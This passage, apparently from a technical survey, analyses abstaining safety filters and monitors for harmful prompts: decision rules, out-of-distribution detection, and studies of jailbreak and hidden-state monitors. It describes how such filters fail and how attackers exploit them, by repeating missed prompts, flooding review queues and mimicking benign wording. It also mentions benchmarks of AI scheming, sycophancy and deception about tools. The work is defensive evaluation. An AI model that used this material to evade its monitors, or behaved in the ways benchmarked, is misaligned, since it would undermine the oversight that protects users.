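If the fallback blocks a share b of the benign prompts it receives and passes a share m of the harmful ones, then

effective FPR = FPR + (benign abstain rate) × b,

effective miss rate = miss rate + (harmful abstain rate) × m.

Blocking every abstained prompt means b = 100% and m = 0%, and passing every one means b = 0% and m = 100%. The last column below assumes a fairly good fallback, with b = 5% and m = 10%. Each cell gives the effective FPR, then the effective miss rate.

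| Benign-side / harmful-side acceptance | Block all abstained prompts | Pass all abstained prompts | Fairly good fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 95% | 17.4%, 2.5% | 2.5%, 17.4% | 3.2%, 4.0% |
| 99% / 95% | 15.4%, 2.5% | 0.5%, 36.1% | 1.2%, 5.9% |
| 99% / 99% | 34.1%, 0.5% | 0.5%, 34.1% | 2.2%, 3.9% |

If the operator has no real fallback and passes the prompts on which the filter abstains, the filter in the first row does worse than a plain cut-off. A two-way filter that blocks every score above 1.96 also has a false-positive rate of 2.5%, but it misses 14.9% of harmful prompts instead of 17.4%. The four-outcome rule's extra misses are the harmful prompts that score above 4.96, which it treats as novel.

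More abstention can also raise the effective false-positive rate. With the fairly good fallback, the rate rises from 1.2% in the second row to 2.2% in the third, although the filter itself wrongly blocks 0.5% of benign prompts in both. This is because the third setting sends more than twice as many benign prompts to the fallback, which wrongly blocks some of them.

The operator has to measure b and m on abstained prompts because these are harder than average. A reviewer who is right about 99% of ordinary prompts may do much worse on prompts that resemble both classes.

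### Setting a price or a limit

Three classical formulations choose the abstention region by optimisation. They all use the probability p that an input is harmful.

Chow's rule assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong verdict and λ to an abstention, and the filter chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. If p is the probability that an input is harmful, the expected loss is p for passing it, 1 − p for blocking it, and λ for abstaining, so the filter abstains if p lies between λ and 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, it gives a verdict only if that verdict has at least a 90% probability of being correct.

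The same comparison works with unequal costs. Suppose a missed harmful prompt has a cost of 20, a wrongly blocked benign one a cost of 1, and a review a cost of 0.1. Passing a prompt has the lowest expected cost if 20p < 0.1, or p < 0.005, and blocking has the lowest if p > 0.9. In the example with 100,000 prompts, these limits correspond to scores of 1.27 and 3.76. The filter blocks about 8 benign prompts, misses 42 harmful ones and sends 10,878 prompts to review, for a total cost of about 1,930. The total for the four-outcome rule at its 99% / 95% setting is about 2,505.

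Chow's rule does better in this example because it is given the costs and the base rate, and because every prompt comes from one of the two classes. Like any rule based on confidence alone, it would still pass a prompt scoring −10 and block one scoring 15 instead of abstaining.

Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, study an operator who cannot price a review but knows how many the reviewers can handle. They minimise the share of inputs that get a wrong verdict, subject to

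P(abstain) ≤ δ.

The best filter abstains on as many inputs as the limit allows, choosing those whose p is closest to 1/2. Shekhar and colleagues credit Chow with an early version of this result, from 1957. The solution has the same form as Chow's rule with equal penalties for the two kinds of error, but the operator has to estimate the width of the abstention band from data. Unlabelled traffic is enough for this, because the operator only needs to count the inputs that fall in the band.

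The guarantee that the filter stays within the limit requires a safety margin of √(72 log(4m)/m) for m unlabelled inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the margin is 28 percentage points, which is larger than most review budgets. Reducing it to one point would take about 13 million inputs. An operator would do better to choose an abstention band and check it on fresh traffic. With 10,000 fresh prompts, the standard error of an abstain rate near 5% is 0.2 points.

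If reviewers could handle 5,000 of the 100,000 prompts in the example, the best filter would abstain on prompts scoring between about 1.72 and 4.34. It would send 809 harmful prompts to review, pass 101 and block 90, and on average it would block fewer than one benign prompt. The filter would mainly select prompts for review, because harmful prompts are too rare for it to classify most of them with confidence.

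*Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) instead fixes the error rate among the verdicts and minimises the share of inputs left undecided. This allows error rates below the Bayes rate, the lowest that any classifier without abstention can reach. The table shows the resulting abstention rates for the same two normal distributions, assuming equal numbers of benign and harmful prompts.

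| Error rate among verdicts | Share left undecided |
|---|---|
| 6.7% (the Bayes rate) | 0% |
| 3.3% | 10% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 65% |

Ndaoud and colleagues also prove a more optimistic result for such mixtures. If the classes are more than half as far apart as they would need to be to reach the target without abstaining, the share left undecided approaches zero as the target error does. But the result describes a limit, and the convergence can be slow. In the example, reaching 1% without abstaining would take a distance of 4.65 between the means. The actual distance of 3 is about two thirds of that, and the filter still leaves 28% undecided.

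### Adding unfamiliar inputs

These formulations all assume that every input belongs to a known class. Two more recent papers add a third source of unfamiliar inputs and ask when a classifier should decline to predict. Both use two quantities: r(x), the probability that the best available verdict is wrong, and

g(x) = p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar),

which is high for inputs that are more typical of the unfamiliar source.

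In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) limit the share of traffic on which the system abstains, and within that limit minimise a weighted sum of wrong verdicts on familiar inputs and acceptances of unfamiliar ones. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) require the system to accept at least a share t of familiar inputs. They then minimise a weighted sum of the error rate on accepted familiar inputs (weight 1 − α) and the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted (weight α). They call the share of familiar inputs accepted the true-positive rate and the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted the false-positive rate, whether or not those inputs are harmful.

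Both problems have the same kind of solution, a threshold on a weighted sum of r and g. In the version by Franc and colleagues, the system abstains if

r(x) + [αt / (1 − α)] g(x) > λ,

where λ is now a threshold that depends on the distributions. With α = 0.5 and t = 0.9, the weight on g is 0.9. The table uses these values and λ = 0.3.

| Prompt | r | g | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary recipe question | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | give a verdict |
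| question about mixing cleaners | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.46 | abstain |
| request in cipher | 0.02 | 50 | 45.02 | abstain |
| slightly odd, slightly unclear request | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.34 | abstain |

Narasimhan and colleagues show that the rule reduces to Chow's rule when g has no weight, and to a pure test for unfamiliar inputs when r has no weight. The last prompt in the table would get a verdict if the system tested r and g separately against 0.3, but the system abstains because it tests their sum. Like the difference between two detectors' distances, the sum does not show whether an input is ambiguous or novel, so the operator should store both terms.

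The choice of constraint matters during an attack. Suppose unfamiliar attacks rise to 10% of traffic. If the system may abstain on only 5% of all inputs, it must accept at least half of these attacks. If its only constraint is to accept 95% of familiar inputs, it can reject every attack it recognises, but the queue grows with the attack. Franc and colleagues prefer the second constraint because it does not depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs, which operators rarely know and which changes over time.

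Neither rule specifies g. Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably learn a near-optimal rule from familiar data alone if it has to work for every possible distribution, because the same familiar data are compatible with many kinds of unfamiliar input, and each requires a different rule. One-class detectors avoid this problem by assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the feature space. Under that assumption, g is high exactly where familiar inputs are rare, so a density threshold is the right test. But attackers have no reason to spread their inputs evenly. Franc and colleagues instead estimate g from unlabelled traffic that contains some unfamiliar inputs, much as BCOPS does.

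| Formulation | Fixes | Minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | the cost of each error and of an abstention | total expected cost |
| Shekhar and colleagues | maximum share of inputs abstained on | share of inputs given a wrong verdict |
| Ndaoud and colleagues | error rate among verdicts | share of inputs abstained on |
| Narasimhan and colleagues | maximum share of all traffic abstained on | weighted sum of wrong verdicts on familiar inputs and unfamiliar inputs accepted |
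| Franc and colleagues | minimum share of familiar inputs accepted | weighted sum of error rate on accepted familiar inputs and unfamiliar inputs accepted |
| Four-outcome rule with conformal thresholds | share of its own class that each detector rejects | nothing |

The four-outcome rule requires the least knowledge, since it can be used without a model of unfamiliar inputs and without knowing the base rate or how serious each type of error is. However, it doesn't guarantee that its abstentions are worthwhile.

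### Network attacks missing from the training data

VX-One (Santillana, 2026) is a small neural network that labels network connections as normal or as one of several families of attack. It abstains if its highest class probability is below a threshold τ, as in Chow's rule. To measure how abstention on unseen attacks changes with τ, Santillana left out one attack family at a time, retrained the model, and tested it on connections from the missing family.

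On UNSW-NB15, a dataset with nine attack families, the results averaged over families were:

| Threshold τ | Abstained | Labelled as a known attack | Labelled normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 37.5% | 55.0% | about 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 97.3% | 0.66% | about 2% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two. Santillana treats the 55.0% as the main problem because the network assigns unseen attacks to families it was trained on. It would also be the main problem for an analyst whose response depends on the kind of attack. But a filter that only decides whether to block would correctly block all of these attacks. For such a filter, the serious errors are the 7.5% labelled normal, and raising the threshold to 0.99 removes about three quarters of them.

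The 97.3% abstention rate is desirable because the operator wants the network to abstain on unseen attacks. The drawback is the number of familiar connections that the same threshold sends to review, which this sweep does not measure because it covers only the missing families. The rates are also averages across families that differ widely. At a threshold of 0.50, the network abstained on 92% of one family and 3% of another.

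The same method failed on CIC-IDS2017, another intrusion dataset. Even at a threshold of 0.99, the network abstained on only 17.8% of connections from the missing families. When it labelled these connections, it called an average of 94.5% of them normal. For five of the seven missing families, the median of the highest class probability was at least 0.999, so any threshold low enough to accept ordinary traffic would accept most of these attacks too. Santillana concludes that the method has no usable operating point on this dataset.

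A simple one-class detector did not fix this failure, which one would expect from a confidence threshold. Santillana also fitted a Mahalanobis distance to normal connections only. Its AUROC for the missing families ranged from 0.65 to 0.87 on UNSW-NB15 and from 0.00 to 0.57 on CIC-IDS2017, where many attacks looked more typical than normal traffic.

Retraining with labelled examples of the new family helped more than any change of threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, it raised the network's abstention rate on the new attacks in UNSW-NB15 from 37.5% to 87.9%, and the network classified known families almost as well as before. On CIC-IDS2017 the network still never abstained at that threshold, but the AUROC of a separate output that only distinguishes attacks from normal traffic rose from 0.783 to 0.969.

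### A second look at uncertain prompts

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested a fallback on jailbreak prompts. CTO is a language model for security work, with about 4 billion parameters. A small classifier attached to the model takes about 8 milliseconds to estimate the probability that a prompt is harmful. If the estimate is between 0.3 and 0.7, the model judges the prompt again by generating an answer, which is slower. The test used the WildJailbreak evaluation set, which has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones written in the style of jailbreaks.

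| Method | Prompts sent to the slow judge | Harmful prompts detected | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier, threshold 0.3 | none | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Fast classifier, threshold 0.2 | none | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Fast classifier with fallback | about 34% | 94.4% | 14.8% |
| Slow judge alone | all | 96.6% | 14.3% |

Mayoral-Vilches compares the third row with the first and concludes that the fallback detects more harmful prompts and produces more false positives. But the combined system also uses a different threshold. Outside the uncertain band, it flags any prompt that scores above 0.2. It therefore blocks a prompt that scores 0.25 outright but sends one that scores 0.35 to the fallback.

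The second row is a better comparison because a threshold of 0.2 flags every prompt in the uncertain band, so the combined system differs only when the slow judge clears a prompt. The reported rates imply that the slow judge cleared 3 of the 34 false positives, but also about 22 harmful prompts that the fast classifier had caught. This is very little benefit for reviewing a third of the traffic a second time.

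The slow judge alone has a higher detection rate and a slightly lower false-positive rate than the combined system. The same was true when Mayoral-Vilches reran all the methods on a subset of 510 prompts, where the fast classifier escalated 129. The combined system's advantage is its cost, which relative to judging every prompt slowly is

share escalated + (cost of fast classifier / cost of slow judge).

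With 34% escalated and a fast classifier that costs a tenth as much as the slow judge, this is 44%.

Mayoral-Vilches finds that combining a fast classifier with a slow judge helps if the two make different mistakes. The combination beat either method alone on phishing emails and code review, but did badly at recognising when a model's response is a refusal. The classifier alone was right 96.5% of the time on that task. The judge missed about half of the refusals, so sending it the uncertain cases lowered accuracy to 82.3%. An operator should therefore check that the fallback is more accurate than the classifier on the cases where the classifier abstains.

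### Which benign prompts set the budget

A filter's false-positive rate depends on the benign prompts used to measure it. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, show how much the choice of prompts can matter. They compared monitors that read the hidden states of 15 language models with the models' own refusals. If a model refused 24 of 536 harmless prompts, they set the monitor's threshold so that it also flagged 24. They then compared how many harmful prompts the monitor and the model each caught.

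Of the harmless prompts, 300 were harmless requests wrapped in a jailbreak. The other 236 were ordinary instructions with one or two violent or criminal words added, such as a request for synonyms for "murder" in an essay. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each monitor caught minus the percentage the model refused, in percentage points, depending on which harmless prompts were used to set the threshold. The values are medians over the 15 models.

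| Monitor | All harmless prompts | Jailbreak-style only | Alarming words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden states | −2.0 | −7.9 | +47.1 |
| Neural network on sentence embeddings | +1.2 | +0.8 | +3.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +6.8 | +6.4 | +3.1 |

The linear probe looks excellent with one reference set and worse than the model's own refusals with the other. Mishra and colleagues trained it on harmless prompts, many of which contained alarming words, so it had learned to ignore such words. Its threshold could therefore be much lower when only those prompts were used to set it. At that threshold, however, the probe flagged 59% of the jailbreak-style harmless prompts, while the model itself refused 4%.

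Either kind of prompt may be rare in real traffic. If 0.5% of benign prompts have a jailbreak-style wrapping and the filter flags 59% of those, they add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate. Mishra and colleagues recommend calibrating on difficult harmless prompts. This calibration protects the people who write them, but it may set a stricter threshold than ordinary traffic requires and so miss more attacks. It seems better to set the overall budget on ordinary traffic and report the false-positive rate and the abstain rate separately for each difficult group.

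Their main result also affects operators who pass abstained prompts to the language model and rely on it to refuse the harmful ones. The models refused only 32% of the reworded harmful prompts. Monitors that read the hidden state just before the reply detected up to 44% with the same number of false alarms, but they mostly detected the model's inclination to refuse. Such a monitor is likely to miss the same prompts as the model, so adding one would probably give little extra protection.

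Counting refusals exaggerates the danger, though. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for set phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. An audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help.

### What to report

A low false-positive rate means little by itself, as the memory-forensics system that gave no verdicts illustrates. To judge a filter that can abstain, a reader needs:

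- The false-positive rate and the miss rate at one operating point, with a description of the benign and harmful test sets. The rates for difficult benign groups should appear separately.
- The abstain rate for each class, divided into ambiguous and novel inputs, since widening the regions raises one and lowers the other.
- The abstain rate on attack families and benign uses left out of fitting, family by family.
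- The fallback's error rates on the abstained inputs, again by class and cause. Without them, nobody can calculate the effective rates.
- The expected share of harmful inputs in real traffic, which determines the precision of the blocks and the size of the queue.
- A confidence interval for each rate. Five false positives among 1,000 benign prompts give a rate of 0.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. In traffic with 99,000 benign prompts, that is anywhere from about 200 to 1,200 wrongly blocked.

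The interval should also allow for uncertainty in the threshold. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the thresholds depended on about 24 flagged prompts per model, so they drew 1,000 resamples of the test prompts and recalculated the threshold in each one. If many test prompts share a template, the evaluator should resample whole templates.

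## Where the regions fail: overlap, shift and attackers

The error rates so far rely on three assumptions: most harmful inputs lie outside the benign region, the features reflect harm rather than something that happens to accompany it, and new inputs resemble the calibration examples. These assumptions can fail separately, and each failure needs a different remedy.

### Harmful requests inside the benign region

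A security analyst and a criminal may ask about the same piece of malware, one to study it and the other to deploy it. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested detectors on 70 pairs of such requests. Each pair has one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic, with similar wording. A language model drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them.

The detectors read the hidden states of five language models. Schwarz fitted each detector to 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca. A request's score is its position along the line through the two class averages, and the threshold is the score that 95% of another 100 harmful instructions exceed. The table shows the detectors' results at that threshold on the matched pairs and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

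| Language model | AUROC, AdvBench against XSTest | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful flagged, of 70 | Harmless flagged, of 70 | XSTest flagged, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 | 0 |

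The detectors caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. An operator who had tested them only on XSTest would have expected a false-positive rate of about 1% at most. Abstaining would spare users with harmless requests a wrong refusal, but it would send most of the legitimate requests on the topic to reviewers.

The scores do carry some information about harm, since the harmful request scores higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But suppose one pair scores 2 (harmless) and 4 (harmful), and a pair on a more alarming topic scores 6 and 8. Both pairs are in the right order, yet a threshold of 3 flags the harmless request at 6, and a threshold of 7 misses the harmful one at 4. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the detectors still got 32 to 46 of the 140 requests wrong.

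More flexible classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts made the opposite mistake. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Training on the matched pairs worked much better. On the three models that Schwarz tested this way, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate fell to between 4% and 11% on held-out pairs. The hidden states therefore contain the distinction, but a detector trained on harmful and harmless prompts that differ greatly doesn't learn to use it. This is encouraging for operators who can collect matched pairs, but a classifier using only word counts also reached an AUROC of 0.955 after training on the pairs, so part of the improvement may come from wording patterns of the model that wrote them.

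Better training cannot remove all of the overlap. Schwarz points out that whether a request is harmful depends on its text, the sender's intent and the context, including whether the sender has authorisation. A detector receives only the text, so a useful fallback would use other evidence, such as verified credentials.

### Features that follow wording, topic or source

A detector can also fail because its features represent how harmful requests are phrased rather than whether they are harmful. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines on the hidden states of seven language models, using one benign and one harmful dataset at a time. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two new datasets.

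To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that a request for instructions to make a weapon became one for instructions to make bread. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. The researchers then used GPT-4o to paraphrase two of the sets to remove the characteristic phrasing, and the share flagged fell to between 0% and 17%.

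These shares depend on what "accuracy" means in the paper. At one point, Wang and colleagues predict that accuracy on the harmless versions will fall if the classifiers understand harm, and that use of the word would reverse their conclusion. But they also say that high accuracy on paraphrased prompts means the classifiers correctly identified them as benign, so accuracy must mean the share labelled benign.

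In the same study, a simple classifier based on short word sequences was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets. This shows that wording is enough to separate the datasets, but not that the hidden-state classifiers rely on it. The rewriting experiments are stronger evidence that they do. T3's best results may have a similar explanation, since its safe and harmful items mostly came from different collections.

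Wang and colleagues also report that their classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, while Schwarz's flagged almost none. The two studies used different layers, training data and thresholds. A good result on XSTest is apparently weak evidence that another detector will do well, or that the same detector will do well on other harmless prompts.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, examines a very simple benign-side detector for responses. It averages the embeddings of known safe responses and scores a new response by its cosine similarity to that average. Let μ_s and μ_u be the average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses. If every embedding has length 1, the average score of safe responses exceeds that of unsafe ones by

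(‖μ_s‖² − μ_u·μ_s) / ‖μ_s‖.

This can be negative. With μ_s = (0.8, 0) and μ_u = (0.9, −0.1), safe responses score 0.8 on average and unsafe ones 0.9, so the unsafe responses look safer. Safe examples cannot reveal this, because they determine μ_s but not μ_u.

Kadadekar tested the score on two collections with human safety labels, keeping only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response. Some prompts get more unsafe responses than others, so without this control, a classifier given only the prompt reaches an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The ranges below cover four embedding models.

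| Score | AUROC, BeaverTails | AUROC, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe average | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 |
| Length of the response | 0.529 | 0.595 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 |
| Position along μ_s − μ_u | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 |

Scoring responses by their similarity to the average of the safe examples does about as well as chance, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it does worse than scoring them by length. A score that also uses unsafe examples does better but is far too weak for a filter. At thresholds meant to let through 5% of unsafe responses, it accepts only 15% to 26% of the safe ones on PKU-SafeRLHF.

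Kadadekar limits the conclusion to this score and does not extend it to methods that estimate a support or a density. Those methods can describe the benign region much more accurately, but they also miss unsafe responses in the middle of it.

Unlabelled traffic can sometimes replace the unsafe examples. If a share π_u of the traffic is unsafe, its average embedding μ_m satisfies

μ_s − μ_m = π_u(μ_s − μ_u),

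which points in the right direction but is shorter by a factor of π_u. When 5% of the unlabelled responses were unsafe, random differences between samples mostly drowned out this signal, and the AUROC stayed within about 0.06 of chance. Between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe responses recovered most of the lost performance. This is further evidence for collecting harmful examples, since in most services far fewer than 5% of inputs are harmful.

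### Inputs unlike the calibration examples

Conformal error bounds require exchangeability, which fails when the traffic changes. Testing a filter on unfamiliar inputs is difficult because developers have already trained existing safety models on most known kinds of failure. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with a benchmark, MOOD, that comes with about 85,000 labelled conversations that leave out seven kinds of unsafe behaviour. They train a safety classifier (a "guard model") on these conversations and test it on the seven missing kinds.

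They then add two scores that measure how unusual a conversation is. One is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's hidden state from those of safe conversations. The other is perplexity, which is high if a language model fitted to safe conversations predicts the text poorly. The combined score is

S = S_guard + λ S_unusual,

where λ is as large as possible without lowering recall on familiar unsafe conversations. The table gives the percentage of conversations flagged when the threshold flags 1% of familiar safe ones. All the detectors are based on Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters.

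| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
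| Mean of these seven | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Safe conversations in Swahili | 0.0 | 10.9 | 98.4 | 97.8 |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rises from 38.8% to 45.7%. This average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model already detects well. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%, a slightly larger gain.

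Jailbreaks account for much of the gain. Every method misses over 90% of the conversations in three of the sets. A single false statement about a tool has little effect on perplexity averaged over a whole conversation. The guard model's hidden states may also discard differences that did not matter in its training data, so an unusual conversation can look ordinary.

The 1% false-positive rate applies only to familiar safe conversations. To test unfamiliar ones, Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili. The detector with both scores flagged 97.8% of them. If 2% of a service's benign traffic were in Swahili, the overall false-positive rate would be 2.9% instead of 1%. Perplexity alone gives more than half of the gain in recall and flags 10.9% of the Swahili conversations, which may be a better compromise for a multilingual service.

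With separate thresholds instead of a combined score, the filter could treat the Swahili conversations as novel and abstain. Reviewers would still have to handle them, but perhaps only until some safe Swahili examples were added to the filter's data. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's data reduced the share flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

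Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data would make the extra scores unnecessary. They trained each guard model on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested it on the seventh. To allow for similarities between the kinds, they compared the results with the failures caught by any of the separate guard models trained on one extra kind each. Training on six kinds together did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but about the same on most of the others.

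### What an attacker gains

An attacker chooses inputs after the operator has set the thresholds. Under the four-outcome rule, making a harmful input resemble benign ones does not always get it passed, but it can change the outcome from a block to an abstention. If the operator passes every abstained input, the harmful input then gets through.

Attackers can also repeat a success. If a filter misses 4% of a test set of harmful prompts, an attacker who finds one of those prompts can keep sending it, and the miss rate on that attacker's traffic is then 100%. A miss rate measured on a fixed test set describes attackers who don't learn from their results. Limits on repeated attempts help by slowing this learning.

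A wider abstention region makes some attacks harder, but it also leaves more ordinary inputs without a correct verdict. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) study image classifiers that abstain on any input within a distance γ of the decision boundary, when an attacker can move an input by at most ε. Let F(t) be the share of ordinary inputs that are misclassified or lie within t of the boundary. The classifier then fails to give the right verdict on F(γ) of ordinary inputs, and the attacker can cause a wrong verdict on at most F(ε − γ) of them.

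Suppose ε = 4, F(0) = 5%, F(2) = 12% and F(4) = 30%. Without abstention, the two rates are 5% and at most 30%. With γ = 2, both are at most 12%. This reasoning applies to small changes, such as slightly altered pixels. Completely rewriting a prompt can move it much further than any practical abstention margin.

Attackers can also flood the review queue. Suppose reviewers can check 5,000 prompts a day and normally receive 4,000. If an attacker adds 16,000 odd but harmless prompts, the reviewers can check only a quarter of the queue. The operator can then pass the unreviewed prompts, which lets through three quarters of the harmful ones in the queue, or block them, which turns away three quarters of the ordinary users in the queue.

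An operator can limit each account's share of the queue and group near-identical prompts so that one decision covers them all. It also helps to decide in advance what happens when the queue is full, with stricter treatment for the most serious kinds of harm.

### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

Some theoretical results allow test inputs of any kind, including ones an attacker has chosen. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove that a classifier can keep both its errors on such inputs and its abstentions on familiar inputs low. They make three assumptions:

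- A fixed rule determines the correct label from the input alone, and it is the same in training and in use.
- The rule belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension d. This is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is.
- The learner has n labelled training examples and n unlabelled inputs from the traffic it will have to classify.

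Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit an ordinary classifier h to the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for another rule that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the unlabelled inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the unlabelled batch.

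The correct rule agrees with h on the training examples, so it is always one of the candidates. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the algorithm could pick the correct rule and would continue. The algorithm also never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on new inputs from the same distribution.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the new traffic is at most 2ε and the abstain rate on familiar inputs is at most ε, where

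ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million examples of each kind, ε is 3.4%. A linear classifier on 4,096 features has d = 4,097, which raises ε to 69% and makes the bound on errors too loose to be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes every learner needs a number of labelled examples proportional to d/ε², so a better algorithm would not, in general, remove the need for large samples.

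The unlabelled inputs let the algorithm stop an attacker from repeating a success, which a filter with an abstention region fixed in advance cannot do. If thousands of copies of one misclassified prompt arrive, h and the correct rule disagree on a large share of the batch, and the algorithm finds a rule that exposes the disagreement.

The guarantee is much weaker against rare attacks, because it limits errors as a share of all traffic. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, a filter that misses all of them has an error rate of only 0.1%. The abstention rate on the new traffic also has no fixed limit. Under the theorem, it can exceed the rate on familiar inputs by as much as the difference between the two distributions, which can be 100%.

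The first assumption fails for the overlapping requests described earlier, since the same words can be harmful from one person and harmless from another. Goldwasser and colleagues show that when even the best rule has an error rate η, no method can guarantee errors and abstentions below a level proportional to √η. If η is 1%, √η is 10%, so a little overlap can weaken the guarantee a lot.

### When detection cannot be learned

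Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask what a detector can learn from familiar data alone. They call the task learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best rule in its class for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They prove that no algorithm can do this for any non-trivial class of rules if all combinations are allowed.

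Regions can fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, because the right decision depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and familiar training data cannot show that. Suppose a region contains 10% of familiar inputs and half of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of traffic is unfamiliar, accepting the region causes errors on 0.5% of all inputs and rejecting it causes errors on 9.9%, so the detector should accept it. If half of traffic is unfamiliar, accepting the region causes errors on 25% of inputs and rejecting it causes errors on 5%, so the detector should reject it.

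Fang and colleagues show that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, for example if the class of rules has a finite VC dimension and its rules can accept an unlimited number of different points. They also prove that detection can be learnable under narrower conditions, such as a finite feature space with no overlap. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

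This is consistent with the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, who give the learner unlabelled traffic and let it abstain on new inputs without a fixed limit. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the impossible cases become possible under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that lets the required sample size vary from case to case. This standard may be less useful to an operator, because it is hard to know in advance how much data is enough.

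### Learning from reviewed abstentions

Each reviewed abstention gives the operator a labelled example from a region where the detectors had too few. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that updates itself on such inputs. The filter computes the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one. If both distances exceed a threshold, it treats the prompt as unfamiliar, which matches the definition of a novel input. It then adjusts a small share of its parameters using the unfamiliar prompts.

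In tests, the filter identified 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it labelled unfamiliar were jailbreaks. It reached its best detection rate on a new attack after a median of 2 updates, compared with 4 for Llama Guard updated in the same way. The filter's median F1 on familiar prompts after the final updates was 85%. Its training included other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar input, so the detection results partly measure how well it generalises from one jailbreak to another.

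The 96.8% figure would be much lower in ordinary traffic. If half of the test prompts were jailbreaks, the reported figures imply that the filter flags about 3.2% of familiar prompts as unfamiliar. At that rate, with 100 new jailbreaks among 100,000 prompts, it would flag about 96 of the jailbreaks and about 3,150 other prompts. An operator who treated every flagged prompt as an attack would train the filter mostly on false positives, so someone has to label the prompts first.

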